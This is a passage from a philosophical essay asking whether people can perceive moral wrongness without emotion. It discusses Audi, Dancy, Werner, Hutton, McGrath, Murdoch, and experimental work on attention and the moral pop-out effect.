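David Faraci argues against moral perception by comparing it to seeing that someone is angry. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Faraci thinks Norm can see that Vera is angry only because Norm knows that people who scowl and furrow their brows tend to be angry. If perceiving injustice works the same way, it depends on already knowing what makes things unjust. Audi would say that Norm can be sensitive to the connection between scowling and anger without having that belief, as the child is with the stabbing.

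### Dancy's complaint about outrage

Even if we perceive injustice by perceiving its grounds, we still need to know what the felt sense contributes. Jonathan Dancy raised this problem in *Moral Perception* (2010), a response to Audi. Suppose you see a brutal stabbing and feel outraged. Dancy objected that outrage, "even when added to a perception of the base properties" (the grounds), does not seem to produce a perception with moral content, such as a perception of the stabbing's wrongness.

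Audi replies that the sense of wrongness is integrated with the perception, not added to it. Similarly, when you hear a melody in the wind as it howls through open drainpipes, the musical feeling is part of how you hear the wind. You might also see the delicacy of an ink drawing of a bird by seeing its lines and colouring in a certain way.

A feeling is merely added to a perception if, for example, you watch the worker hand out the boxes while you are furious about a parking ticket. You would perceive the disparity and be angry, but you would be just as angry if the boxes were equal. In an integrated experience, your sense of injustice responds to the disparity, and you feel it as a response to the disparity. But this contrast doesn't settle the matter, because Dancy's observer is presumably outraged *about the stabbing*.

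Audi also questions what Dancy means by content. In one sense, your experience represents the wrongdoing just by representing the properties that guarantee it. But this makes moral content too easy to have, since the dog that watches the cat burn perceives some of the same properties and has no moral perception. The felt sense must then be what separates you from the dog, which again raises the question of how a felt sense can represent wrongness.

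If Dancy instead means that the perceiver must believe or at least conceptualise a proposition, such as "this is unjust", Audi thinks the demand is unreasonable. A very young child may see an approaching dog as dangerous, and keep away from it, without any concept of danger as possible harm. In the simplest moral perceptions, we might see an act as wrong in the same way.

I find no better answer to Dancy in Audi's theory than this one, but it comes at a price.

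The child who keeps away from the dog is presumably afraid of it, so the clearest example of seeing something as dangerous without having the concept of danger is also an example of fear. *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* similarly argues that perception has rich content beyond sensory properties, but that this is not enough for perceiving value, because a perceiver represents an evaluative property only by responding in certain ways. Its first model is pain. If the paper is right, Dancy was wrong to doubt that a response could help give a perception moral content, but the responses that do so may be feelings.

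### Is felt unfittingness an emotion?

Audi consistently treats emotion as an optional part of moral perception, and allows in *Moral Perception* (2013) that it can also cause a moral perception or result from one. But moral perception does require a conscious sense of the wrong. This requirement rules out David, as well as a camera that reliably flagged unequal boxes, unless the camera had experiences.

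Some of Audi's descriptions make the conscious sense look affective. Kauppinen remarks that a "phenomenal sense of wrongdoing" sounds a lot like a feeling, and suggests that someone who watches a teenager drown a hamster may simply feel indignation and believe on that basis that the act is wrong. In Audi's example of seeing an old man stabbed in a car park, the full presentation of the wrong includes "our disapprobative shock or distress". Audi also says that a seeming of wrongdoing normally has a positive or negative valence, and speculates that a child's sense of wrongdoing could grow out of fear and aversion. Seeing a babysitter slap a sibling may upset a small child in a way that seeing the sibling cry just as hard over a stubbed toe does not.

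If an observer like Clara denies having any emotion, Hutton could best reply that she feels a mild unease and does not think of it as an emotion. That is quite believable, since many people would hesitate to call mild unease an emotion. Hutton could instead suggest that Clara is like Ben and has what Hume called a calm passion, but this doesn't fit Audi's theory very well, because on that theory the observer does feel the unfittingness.

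The other answer is that felt unfittingness is a sense of mismatch, which need not be affective. You can see at once that a word is misspelled or that a picture hangs crooked. Either may irritate you, but noticing that something is off seems different from being irritated by it. Audi also argues that intuitions are not emotions, because emotions motivate us by their nature, whereas the intuition that an argument is valid does not move anyone to act. Kauppinen replies that this shows only that *some* intuitions are not emotions, and moral ones still might be.

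The comparison with crooked pictures also creates a problem for Audi. If Clara senses only that the size of the box doesn't match the family's need, she has perceived a disparity, which is a base property. To perceive injustice, she must sense that the mismatch is bad, or that the worker should not be doing this. A negative feeling would explain how she senses that. A conscious judgment would explain it too, but then she would be judging rather than perceiving. Audi therefore needs a conscious sense of "this should not happen" that is neither a feeling nor a judgment.

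It may be possible to perceive an injustice without feeling bad about it. Suppose a swindler is delighted to watch his partner cheat a customer. He seems able to sense that the customer is getting less than she is owed, and even that this is unfair, without feeling bad. If his sense of unfairness is perceptual, it is not a negative feeling. But he might only be judging that the trick is unfair, or his delight might be hiding slight discomfort, and he probably couldn't tell which by introspection.

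Audi's theory therefore allows for moral perception without emotion but does not establish that it happens. The unequal boxes support this possibility better than the stabbing does, because it is easier to imagine noticing them calmly. Even if felt unfittingness is affective, it may be too simple to count as an emotion. In that case, the presentation version of the emotion-only claim would be false as stated, but its defenders could keep most of it by replacing "emotion" with "affective state".

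## Learned recognition: wrongness as something a trained observer sees

A forester who recognises a pine at a glance probably has no feelings about it. Audi needs a conscious recognition that is neither an emotion nor a judgment, and the forester's recognition is close to that. If people can learn to recognise wrongness the way foresters recognise pines, an observer like Clara could see that an act is wrong without feeling any emotion.

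Andrew Cullison, Justin McBrayer and Preston Werner defend moral perception along these lines, and Robert Cowan has described how such recognition might work. In *How Naive Is Contentful Moral Perception?* (2023), Werner states the ambitious form of the claim, that people can perceive moral properties in the same sense that they perceive tables, tigers and tomatoes.

### Siegel's method

It is hard to tell by introspection whether an experience represents wrongness or only prompts the thought of it. Susanna Siegel's phenomenal contrast method is an indirect test. You compare an experience that plausibly represents the disputed property with one that clearly doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the two feel different, you ask what best explains the difference.

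Hutton uses the example of sine-wave speech, a recording of a spoken sentence processed until it sounds like a jumble of whistles. If you listen to the whistles, then to the original sentence, and then to the whistles again, you will hear words in them the second time. The recording is the same, so the difference must come from you. A defender of high-level content says that your hearing now represents the sounds as words. A critic could say that you hear the same whistles as before and merely think of the sentence, but Hutton expects anyone who tries it to agree that the sounds themselves seem different. Nobody would suggest that an emotion turned the whistles into words, so if we learn to perceive wrongness in the same way, that would count against the emotion-only claim.

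### Norma and Pathos

The obvious moral version would compare one person before and after moral training. Werner (2016), in *Seeing Right from Wrong*, thinks such cases are possible but too contentious to base the argument on, because people usually develop their moral sensitivity gradually. Werner instead compares two people who see the same thing. In a test for red-green colour blindness, for example, two people can look at the same circle of dots and have clearly different experiences, with only one seeing a number.

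In Werner's version of Harman's example, Norma and Pathos both round a corner and see a burning cat. Norma is an ordinary adult. Pathos, like Barney, understands what others feel but lacks emotional empathy. Werner infers that the scene feels different to the two of them, partly from studies in which people with psychopathic traits react less strongly to signs of distress. In *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience* (2016), the article version of the argument, Werner concludes that only Norma's experience represents badness.

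Assuming that there are moral facts and that people know some of them, Norma's state seems well suited to represent badness. She tends to be in it when something bad is happening around her, and it disposes her to believe that the thing is bad. But Norma and Pathos might also differ in other ways, and Werner tries to exclude several of them:

- Norma may *believe* that the burning is bad. But Pathos could learn a rule against burning cats and practise until he applied it just as quickly, and the scene would still feel different to him.
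- Norma may *want* the cat's suffering to end. But Pathos would want this too if someone paid him $500 for every cat he saved. Norma might even want the fire to continue, if she knew that a gunman would otherwise shoot the children who lit it.
- Norma may *see that the cat is in pain*. But people who lack empathy can see this as well.

These replies are convincing, but each makes Pathos more like Norma, until the two differ only in emotion.

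Werner accepts that emotion plays an integral role in Norma's case and offers two ways to explain it. Her distress might itself be a perception of badness, as the perceptual theory of emotion suggests, or it might alter her visual experience so that the burning looks bad to her. Werner does not choose between these accounts, because Norma perceives badness on either one. But someone defending moral perception without emotion can't use either account, since both rely on her distress.

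### A contrast in feeling

Reiland (2021), in *On Experiencing Moral Properties*, offers a simpler explanation. Norma feels empathy, which has a distinctive feel, and Pathos does not. This accounts for the difference between their overall experiences without supposing that they see anything different.

Reiland complains that Werner treats emotion only as a raw feeling that is not about anything. This is a little unfair, since Werner also argues that Norma's distress may represent the badness of what she sees. But if her distress represents the badness, the contrast gives us no reason to think that her vision does too, and Norma no longer resembles the forester. Werner's argument may show that Norma has *some* state that represents badness, but Hutton could agree and say that the state is an emotion.

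Pathos may see the badness too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that his perceptual system represents moral properties just as Norma's does, and that he fails to respond to them for some other reason, which would make him rather like David. The contrast method cannot rule this out, because Norma's emotions would make her experience feel different from his whether or not the two of them saw the same properties.

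If Werner is right about Pathos, the case supports the emotional side more than its opponents, since it suggests that an observer who lacks empathy does not perceive badness at all. But like Barney's case, it may support only the acquisition version of the emotion-only claim.

A better case for the non-emotional side would compare two people who have the same feelings but different training. Werner suggests in passing that someone who learns how subtle sexual harassment works might come to perceive it where they previously saw nothing wrong. Suppose an experienced personnel officer and a new one sit in on the same meeting, both too tired to feel anything. If the meeting looks different to them, emotion doesn't explain the difference. But the experienced officer has probably also noticed more of the non-moral details, such as a hand that stays too long on a colleague's shoulder, and these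 could explain the difference without any perception of wrongness. Comparing Pathos with Norma avoids this problem because he can see the same non-moral facts as she can, but the two differ in emotion. It is difficult to think of a contrast that holds both emotion and non-moral perception fixed.

### Three ways for wrongness to enter experience

Even if no contrast argument succeeds, perceptual experience might still have moral content. Defenders then need to say how the content gets there.

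One possibility is cognitive penetration by belief. In sine-wave speech, for example, you remember the sentence, and your auditory system uses that memory when it processes the whistles. On Hutton's definition, this counts as cognitive penetration only if the memory affects the processing directly, and not just by making you turn your head. Similarly, the belief that cruelty to animals is wrong might lead someone to see the burning of the cat as wrong.

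Hutton thinks this fails to explain the most interesting cases. In his essay "A Hanging", George Orwell describes a condemned man who steps aside to avoid a puddle. Orwell writes that at that moment he saw "the unspeakable wrongness" of cutting short a life "in full tide". He says he had never realised this before, so he can't have been seeing the hanging through a belief he already held.

The other problem is that a belief cannot pass on a justification it doesn't have. In another of Hutton's cases, Julia has concluded by bad reasoning that homosexuality is wrong. Her belief makes a kiss between two men look wrong to her, and she then believes that it is wrong for these men to kiss. Her new belief seems no better supported than her old one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible defence, which compares Julia's old belief to a pair of sunglasses. When you wear sunglasses,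 your experience depends on them, but the experience justifies your beliefs and the sunglasses don't. Julia's old belief might likewise cause her experience without having to justify anything. The encyclopedia reports that no defender of moral perception has used this reply in print. The reply has a serious drawback, since it implies that Julia is justified in condemning the kiss until she learns why it looks wrong to her.

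Penetration by emotion avoids both problems, and Hutton relies on it more directly than any other defender. Orwell's guilt, like Tolstoy's horror, could make what he and the others are doing look wrong to him, whatever he believed before. But emotions can mislead. Katherine holds no principle against homosexuality, yet she feels outraged when she sees two men kiss, and her outrage makes the kiss look wrong. Hutton agrees that she is no more justified than Julia, so the emotion must itself be justified.

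Hutton argues that an emotion does not need a justified moral belief behind it, so the chain of justification does not restart. Orwell's guilt is justified if the non-moral facts he is aware of make the act wrong and him culpable. Responding this way requires the right emotional habits, which he could have acquired through his upbringing without first having any justified moral belief.

This is a good answer, but it doesn't depend on anything special about emotion. The chain ends because upbringing can train a person to respond correctly without first giving them justified beliefs. If it can train guilt this way, perhaps it can train perception too.

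Learning to see wrongness would be perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception itself. The trained system would respond to an act without relying on a belief or an emotion at the time. Werner distinguishes a belief's influence on an experience as it happens from its influence on how the perceptual system developed. Even if beliefs helped to train the system, Werner argues, the experiences it now produces can justify moral beliefs independently, as an expert's experiences can.

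The trained system must still carry some information about which acts are wrong, but the person need not be able to state it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarising Werner's reply to Faraci, notes that most people can see that something is a chair, although hardly anyone can state a theory of chairs. *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* gives the example of people who sort chicks by sex without being conscious of the precise cues they use.

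The evidence for perceptual learning is also less disputed than the evidence for cognitive penetration. Hutton sees a growing consensus among cognitive scientists that penetration happens, but the encyclopedia says that most of the supporting experiments are questionable, because shifts in attention or poor methods could explain the results. It also reports that when people learn to recognise something, researchers find changes in the perceptual system, not in the cognitive system where new beliefs would show up. None of this research shows that anyone has learned to see *wrongness*, but defenders of non-emotional moral perception can appeal to a process known to exist.

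Penetration by belief and perceptual learning could both produce moral content in an observer who feels nothing at the time. Perceptual learning is more promising, because a critic of penetration by belief can always say that Julia is just inferring quickly from what she believes. But the learning itself may involve emotion. A teacher told the forester which trees were pines. Children may learn which acts are wrong from what adults tell them, but they may also need their own distress to pick out the examples. If so, the acquisition version of the emotion-only claim would be true even if trained observers no longer needed to feel anything.

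Bad teaching is a further problem. Someone brought up among people like Katherine might learn to calmly see a kiss between two men as wrong. A badly taught forester can discover the mistake by examining the cones, but it is unclear what would correct a moral observer, so Crow's challenge to Audi applies here too.

### Does wrongness have a look?

A more basic worry is that the forester learns what pines look like, while wrongness doesn't seem to look like anything. Critics argue that wrongness has no look, so we can't perceive it.

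Cowan replies that "look" is ambiguous. Wrongness does not look a certain way in the sense that red does, but plenty of what we perceive doesn't either. For example, if you see a cat behind a picket fence, you have a sense of a whole cat, although the fence hides parts of it. Reiland answers that you have a sense of a shape continuing behind the fence, and that nothing like this happens when you see that an act is wrong.

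Cowan also compares recognising wrongness to recognising pines. On what Reiland calls the matching model, a forester has a memory that links a certain look to the category "pine", and she recognises a new pine when what she sees matches that look. An expert in ethics might have similar memories for wrongness. Reiland objects that this works for pines only because they look alike, whereas setting fire to a cat, cheating on a wife and committing corporate fraud have nothing visible in common. Thick properties such as cruelty raise the same problem. A medieval torturer and a half-hearted lover who flirts with someone else to hurt you are both cruel, but their actions need not look at all similar.

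According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McBrayer replies that many properties lack a single look. A car looks different from the front and from the side, and a rattlesnake and a loaded gun both look dangerous without looking alike. In the encyclopedia's view, this reply misses the strongest form of the objection, which concerns what it is like to see a moral property, and defenders of moral perception still need to explain what that is like.

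The variety of wrongs may be less of a problem than Reiland suggests, because defenders do not have to claim that we can see corporate fraud. An observer might learn separately what several kinds of visible wrong look like, such as a man looming over someone smaller or a child flinching from a raised hand. But something must then group these looks as looks of *wrongness*, or the observer has only learned to see looming and flinching. Emotion could do this, since many visible wrongs provoke similar feelings. It may also group the snake with the gun, because we fear both.

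An example from language suggests that something other than emotion could do the grouping. "Eye doctor" and "ophthalmologist" sound nothing alike, but someone who knows English may hear them as having the same meaning. Reiland thinks seeing wrongness could work only in this way. The observer would first have an emotion, an intuition or a judgment that the act is wrong, and this would change how the act looks. Wrongness would not need a look of its own, so the original objection would fail.

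But Reiland does not think this happens. Many philosophers deny that we literally hear meanings, and the change in how the act looks seems to explain nothing. Norma sees the burning, feels empathy, has the intuition that the act is wrong and comes to believe it. Reiland argues that this already explains both her belief and how her experience differs from Pathos's. Hutton answers the charge of redundancy by saying that the perception might represent a wrongness that the emotion does not. Defenders of non-emotional moral perception cannot use this answer, because an intuition or judgment that the act is wrong already represents it as wrong.

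### Recognition without moral content

Sarah McGrath's reliability theory, which seemed to suit David, avoids these difficulties because it does not require wrongness to be part of the experience. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, people learn to detect morally relevant things, such as the whimper of a kicked dog, and form moral beliefs in response.

McGrath's 2025 paper describes how this might work in the case of the parent who strikes a child. If you have had the right moral education, a process you are not aware of leads you from seeing the blow to judging it cruel. McGrath does not count this process as an inference, because it starts from an experience rather than a belief. Väyrynen, however, would describe something very similar as a habitual inference. If the process is reliable, the judgment can be knowledge.

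McGrath now thinks that feelings help with this. A sense that something is off draws the observer's attention to the right features, and feelings may also help the observer get from how the act looks to a judgment about it. But McGrath holds that people can make moral judgments without this help. You can learn that a friend's shirt is blue by seeing it or by reading it in a text message. Similarly, an observer who feels nothing might know that an act was cruel without having what McGrath calls a moral experience.

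McGrath uses the same comparison against Hutton's argument from Wilma, who changed her mind by reading a novel. A reader of *The Scarlet Letter* learns that Hester's letter is scarlet without seeing it, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that experiences of colour are not perceptual. McGrath therefore allows for David's case, but also comes close to the appreciation version of the emotion-only claim, because David lacks the privileged access to value that affect provides.

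In *Perception and Intuition of Evaluative Properties*, Lyons distinguishes perception from perceptual experience. On Lyons's general theory of perception, a belief is perceptual because of the kind of system that produces it, not because of what the person experiences. If David's visual system had learned to produce the belief that the burning is wrong, he would perceive the wrongness even though it was not part of his experience.

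This theory probably suits David best, but Lyons doubts that people often perceive value this way and thinks it much more plausible that we intuit it, in the everyday sense of knowing something without knowing how we know it.

Whether David perceives the wrongness or intuits it may not matter much to the dispute about emotion, because either way he forms a moral belief without inferring it and without feeling anything. But a defender of the presentation version can reply that nothing *presents* the wrongness to him. He just finds himself believing that the act is wrong, as you might find yourself believing that a stranger is lying without being able to say why. David has perception-like access to value if such access requires only a trained and reliable response, but not if it requires an experience of value.

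## Attention to what matters, and the experiments on moral vision

The experienced personnel officer may simply notice more than the new one does. That possibility is awkward for those who argue that perception has moral content, but an older tradition in ethics holds that this kind of noticing is a large part of what makes someone good.

Laurence Blum describes a subway car in which John and Joan have seats and a few other passengers are standing, including a woman in her thirties with two fairly full shopping bags. John has seen her but isn't paying her much attention, while Joan is distinctly aware that she is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, quote Blum's verdict that Joan "perceives a morally relevant value in the situation that John does not." John may share all of Joan's principles, and he might jump up at once if someone pointed the woman out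 to him.

Iris Murdoch thought that much of moral life happens at this early stage. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a woman who feels that her son has married beneath him. The woman treats her daughter-in-law well but privately finds her noisy and undignified. Suspecting herself of snobbery and jealousy, she decides to look again and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and high-spirited. She had always behaved well toward her daughter-in-law, so only her perception improved. Murdoch held that we see other people accurately only through "just and loving" attention to them. Denham (2011) explains in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* that Murdoch sometimes called this attention compassion and expected right conduct to follow from it.

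John McDowell compares values to colours, which on one popular view are real even though they depend in some way on how perceivers respond. People agree about colours much more than about values, and McDowell attributes this difference to expertise. Nearly everyone can see colours, but seeing what a bird-watcher sees takes training, and the virtuous person's sensitivity to value is a trained skill of that kind.

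### What attention can explain

None of this settles what Joan's experience represents. It might present the woman's discomfort *as* a reason to help, which would be moral content. Or it might only make the discomfort stand out. Vance and Werner recommend the second reading, because it avoids the disputes about whether wrongness has a look or can cause anything. Their theory, attentional moral perception, makes two claims:

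- Perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to the base properties of acts and situations.
- Where attention goes influences moral judgments and decisions, so changing the first can change the second.

Almost any visible feature can be a base property in the right context. Being red has no moral significance in itself, but it matters that the traffic light was red when the car hit the pedestrian. Vance and Werner don't require attention to be perfect, and they accept that people often miss what is morally relevant.

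Vance and Werner use the theory to explain three abilities of the virtuous person. She notices things that others overlook, as Joan does. She recognises that a situation calls for moral thought before she applies any moral theory to it. And she is less likely to be mistaken about features such as suffering, perhaps because she catches an expression someone quickly hides. Vance and Werner find the third ability the hardest to document, since deciding who is accurate about what matters risks assuming a particular moral theory. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, offers a more direct argument for it. When an arrow on a screen points to where a target is about to appear, people report the target's features more accurately than when the arrow points elsewhere. Someone attending to the woman's face should likewise be less likely to misread it.

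The best evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment by Teoh and colleagues, which Vance and Werner describe. Participants accepted or rejected divisions of money between themselves and an anonymous partner, with $50 each as the default. When they had only 1.5 seconds to decide, their generosity depended strongly on whose payoff they looked at first. When they had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference. In some trials the experimenters chose at random which payoff a participant had to look at first, and this also affected generosity, so a tendency of generous people to look at other people's payoffs can't fully explain the result.

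Civai, Capraro and Polonio found something similar with punishment. People who could respond to an injustice between two others tended to look up the offender's payoff and then punish. When the experimenters showed them the victim's payoff instead, the preference for punishment disappeared.

The evidence for the first claim is more mixed. In studies by Garon and colleagues, participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to return a lost wallet, while the researchers tracked their eyes. Among both autistic and non-autistic participants, those who looked more often at faces gave better justifications for their decisions. Faces do reveal base properties such as distress, but people look at faces for many reasons. In another study that Vance and Werner cite, participants had to report which side of a screen had more dots. On some trials they earned more for choosing a particular side,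 right or wrong, and on these trials they looked less at the gaps that would have revealed the correct answer. Vance and Werner count this as support, because the gaps helped to determine whether an answer was a cheat. But these participants were directing their attention away from a base property. They may have had to register the gaps to avoid them, but it seems at least as likely that they were looking at the side that paid more.

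### Tolstoy at the guillotine

Hutton accepts that people's attention works roughly this way, but objects that it cannot do everything philosophers have wanted from moral perception, such as provide moral knowledge. Some base properties cannot be perceived. For example, a racially coded remark may be offensive because of the history of a phrase, and listening more closely won't reveal that history. Hutton's more serious objection is that even perfect attention to base properties gives you only non-moral facts. No description of the woman and her shopping bags entails that Joan ought to stand up, so Joan needs some further capacity to get from the facts to the moral conclusion.

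Vance and Werner claim only that attention allows for an "indirect detection" of moral properties, and they say little about how the detection is completed. McGrath's trained, reliable judgment could complete it. Hutton could fairly reply that this judgment is the further capacity that attention lacks, but that capacity need not be emotional. Orwell's guilt doesn't cross the gap by valid inference either, and if upbringing can train guilt to cross it, perhaps it can train judgment too.

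The second objection concerns moral conversions such as Tolstoy's. In *A Confession*, Tolstoy writes that he understood the execution to be a crime "not just with my intellect but with my whole being". Hutton points out that Tolstoy, like Fred, already knew the non-moral facts. If a friend had mentioned the thump of a falling head during an argument about progress, it would have been a weak objection. So if the execution had only drawn Tolstoy's attention to these facts, he should have kept applying his theory to them and concluded, as before, that capital punishment is sometimes warranted.

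This assumes that attention can change a person's mind only by supplying a new fact. The money experiment suggests otherwise, since the order in which people looked at two payoffs affected how much each one counted. Tolstoy may have believed for years that progress outweighed the harm of executions without thinking about that harm for more than a moment.

I don't think this reply gets all the way, though.

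The effect on generosity vanished when people had ten seconds to think, while Tolstoy's change of mind lasted. More importantly, his new belief was of a different kind from his old one. He concluded that executions were wrong even if everyone since the creation had found them necessary, not that they did more harm than he had supposed. More attention to the harm might have made him want stronger evidence that executions promote progress, but it doesn't obviously explain why he stopped thinking that such evidence was relevant.

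According to Hutton, Tolstoy felt horror and repugnance and based his new belief on them. This is plausible, but the passage Hutton quotes mentions neither emotion. Tolstoy speaks of understanding and of "the instincts of my own soul", and he was writing more than twenty years after the event. It would be surprising if he had felt no horror at a public beheading, but it is harder to know whether the horror changed his mind.

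### What directs attention

Hutton also suspects that emotion produces attentional moral perception, because emotions capture attention. If a remark makes you angry, you keep looking at the speaker, and you may then notice a wry smile, realise that the insult was friendly mockery, and calm down. A virtuous person tends to have fitting emotions, so her attention tends to fall on what matters. On this view, Joan notices the woman's discomfort because she has begun to feel something about it.

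That first feeling, however, must depend on some monitoring of the environment that happens before attention, as Hutton grants in a note. If this monitoring is crude, and responds mainly to things like shouting and sudden movement, emotion could still explain most of the difference between Joan and John. But crude monitoring would not pick up a woman quietly shifting her grip on two shopping bags. So either Joan's monitoring is already quite sophisticated, or she has a habit of looking at how people are doing. In both cases, part of what distinguishes her from John comes before the feeling.

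The studies don't show whether feeling less makes people attend less or the reverse. Vance and Werner cite findings that people with psychopathic traits look less at other people's eyes. They might look less because they feel less, or looking less might give them less to respond to. Civai and colleagues randomly chose which payoff to reveal to participants, so empathy couldn't affect which information they got. Participants with more affective empathy reacted more strongly to whichever payoff they saw.

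Murdoch's answer was love, which is easy to mistake for Hutton's answer. The mother-in-law's jealousy and resentment distorted her view, and she corrected it by deliberate effort. Murdoch wrote of "the capacity to love, that is to see", and Denham stresses that Murdoch did not regard moral judgments as disguised emotions. Love in this sense is closer to a lasting concern than to an episode of emotion such as horror. A father watching his children at a playground may feel nothing in particular for minutes at a time and still notice immediately when one of them is being left out.

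If Murdoch is right, Clara could perceive a wrong without feeling any emotion at the time, but Barney might not perceive it if his lack of empathy leaves him without this concern. Murdoch's view is closest to the acquisition version of the emotion-only claim, though it doesn't quite match any of the three versions. The acquisition version concerns only how people come to perceive value, while Murdoch thinks love must remain afterwards. McDowell's view is closer to the acquisition version. Hutton notes that McDowell credits our ability to "spot" values to the "training of feelings", and suggests that for writers in this tradition, talk of perception may always have been a metaphor.

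Toribio (2024), in *Seeing Wrongness*, points out that many people who sincerely believe in equality sometimes act on biases they would disown, without seeing that they are doing anything wrong. Toribio draws on Jessie Munton's account of prejudice, on which a person can be prejudiced without holding any particular false belief, because some information comes to mind too easily. When such a person learns that someone is a Muslim, for example, facts about terrorism become salient. Munton calls this pattern of more and less accessible information a salience structure. Toribio proposes that virtuous people have salience structures too, organised around moral categories instead of race or gender.

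This would explain how a kind person can miss a wrong, because sympathy does not help if the relevant facts never come to mind. It also gives the non-emotional side an alternative to Hutton's account, since practice and exposure can make information more accessible with or without feeling. But Toribio leaves the question of how we represent moral categories to a separate theory, and some information may be accessible mainly because it once upset us.

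### Words and faces

Toribio also complains that the experiments Vance and Werner rely on have more to do with memory than with perception. In the best known, from Gantman and Van Bavel's *The moral pop-out effect* (2014), participants saw strings of letters for a few hundredths of a second and decided whether each was a word. They recognised moral words, such as "kill" and "should", more often than non-moral words of similar length and frequency, such as "die" and "could". The difference appeared only when the words were barely visible, shown for roughly 40 to 60 milliseconds.

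The effect is small but seems to be real. Gantman and Van Bavel's *Exposure to Justice Diminishes Moral Perception* reports a later experiment in which 79 students saw each string for 40 milliseconds, followed by a row of ampersands to interrupt further processing. Participants detected 63% of the moral words and 58% of the others. The researchers analysed data from the first 39 participants before deciding to recruit more, which raises the risk of a false positive. However, an independent laboratory has replicated the basic effect with a longer list of words.

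That laboratory belonged to Firestone and Scholl, who argued in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas* (2015) that the effect is not specific to morality. Toribio reports that they found the same advantage for fashion words, such as "stiletto", and transport words, such as "route". They attribute the advantage to the words within each category being related to one another, unlike the comparison words. People recognise "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor", because reading "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to retrieve from memory. Reading "crime" could do the same for "punishment".

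Gantman and Van Bavel have some evidence against this explanation. Before the word task, their 79 participants looked at a poster of eleven men wanted for murder. One version had "arrested" stamped across two faces, and the other had it across eight. People who saw eight arrests were worse at detecting moral words. If related words were all that mattered, the poster with more "arrested" stamps should, if anything, have helped. The researchers think that seeing justice done satisfied a need and so made moral words harder to spot, much as eating a meal makes food words harder to spot. But a need could make a word easier to retrieve from memory without changing how the letters look, so this doesn't show that the effect is perceptual.

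Firestone and Scholl pressed both complaints in a 2016 reply, *"Moral Perception" Reflects Neither Morality Nor Perception*. The same year, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, they argued much more generally against the claim that beliefs, desires and emotions directly change what we see. One of their tests concerned a report that people who recall a bad deed see the world as darker. In *“Top-Down” Effects Where None Should Be Found*, they compare this with the old theory that El Greco painted elongated figures because an eye defect made everything look elongated to him. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions should have cancelled out. Similarly, if guilt made a room look darker, it would also darken the grey patches people use to report the room's brightness. The effect should then have cancelled out, but it persisted, so it probably came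 from people's judgments and not from their vision.

Even if the pop-out effect were perceptual, the participants would not have perceived that something was wrong, because nobody in the experiment did anything wrong. Recognising the word "evil" is no more perceiving evil than recognising the word "pine" is perceiving a tree. The participants did not perceive base properties either, apart from the letters. The result bears a little on the role of emotion, because moral words kept their advantage after Gantman and Van Bavel adjusted for how positive or negative, extreme and arousing each word was.

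In another experiment, Anderson and colleagues paired photographs of neutral faces with descriptions such as "threw a chair at his classmate" or "passed a man on the street". They then showed a different image to each of the viewer's eyes, which makes people see the two images alternately. Faces paired with a bad deed stayed visible for longer. Toribio attributes this to a general tendency to remember negative information, and knows of no experiment that paired the faces with negative non-social information. But Anderson and colleagues report, in a summary that Vance and Werner quote, that these faces also stayed visible for longer than faces paired with positive or negative non-social information. So bad behaviour in particular may matter, though many of the deeds were also threatening. Nothing wrong is visible in the face itself. What viewers had learned about a person affected whether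 they saw his face, but this is not a perception of wrongness or of the features that made his act wrong.

### Harm, intention and cause

Experiments that show people actual scenes come closer. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity in 20 students who were watching a small cross for changes. Behind the cross, pictures of people being helped or harmed appeared for 300 milliseconds each. One kind was common and the other rare, and the researchers later swapped them to compare responses to the same pictures. Harmful scenes produced a different brain response when they were rare than when they were common, and the difference appeared within 100 to 250 milliseconds. For helpful scenes, the difference appeared only at 300 to 400 milliseconds. Neither response depended on whether the task required the students to attend to the pictures.

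If this result holds up in larger samples, it suggests the brain detects harmful scenes before attention is involved, which is the sort of monitoring Hutton's account requires. The students rated the harmful and helpful pictures as about equally arousing, but Sun and colleagues concede that the early response may reflect threat, negative emotion, or conspicuous details such as blood. At most, the brain is responding to harm, which is a base property.

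Intention is another such feature. In *The Speed of Morality*, Jean Decety and Stephanie Cacioppo (2012) showed people short scenes in which someone was hurt on purpose or by accident. They reported that brain activity distinguished the two after only 62 milliseconds, near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, a region linked to understanding other people's intentions. A difference in the amygdala, a region often linked to emotion, followed at 122 milliseconds. Taken at face value, this order supports the view that we register what someone is doing before we feel anything about it. But 62 milliseconds is barely enough time for a signal to travel from the eye to the cortex, and scalp recordings give only a rough idea of where activity begins. Infants seem sensitive to similar features. *Neural signatures to prosocial and antisocial interactions in young infants* reports that babies'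 brains respond differently, at an early stage of processing, to one character helping another and to one hindering another. Much more evidence would be needed to show that the babies perceive the hindering as wrong.

Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez (2018) showed that a visual illusion can change people's moral judgments. Their participants watched an animation of a car collision in which a person was injured, but it was unclear whether one car had pushed the other. Adding details unrelated to the accident created the illusion that it had, and participants' moral judgments shifted accordingly. This is good evidence that vision supplies a base property, causation, and that moral judgment relies on it. It also loosely supports the second claim of attentional moral perception, although the experiment changed how the event looked and not only where people attended. Participants may still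 have judged the event to be wrong without perceiving its wrongness.

A better experiment would be difficult to design, because a researcher cannot change whether an act is wrong while keeping everything else about it the same. An act's wrongness depends on its base properties, so the researcher has to change at least one of those too, and people may be responding to that property alone, without perceiving wrongness.

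One possible test is modeled on research on faces. After people stare at an angry face for a while, a neutral one looks slightly friendly, and some philosophers take this kind of adaptation as evidence that vision represents emotional expressions. If watching a long series of cruel acts made a mildly unkind one look innocent, and the effect carried over between acts with no visible features in common, that would be some evidence for moral content. The effect would have to change how the act looks, not only the standard people use to judge it. Hutton reports that defenders of moral content have so far found no experimental evidence for it.

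## The view that value is grasped before emotion responds to it

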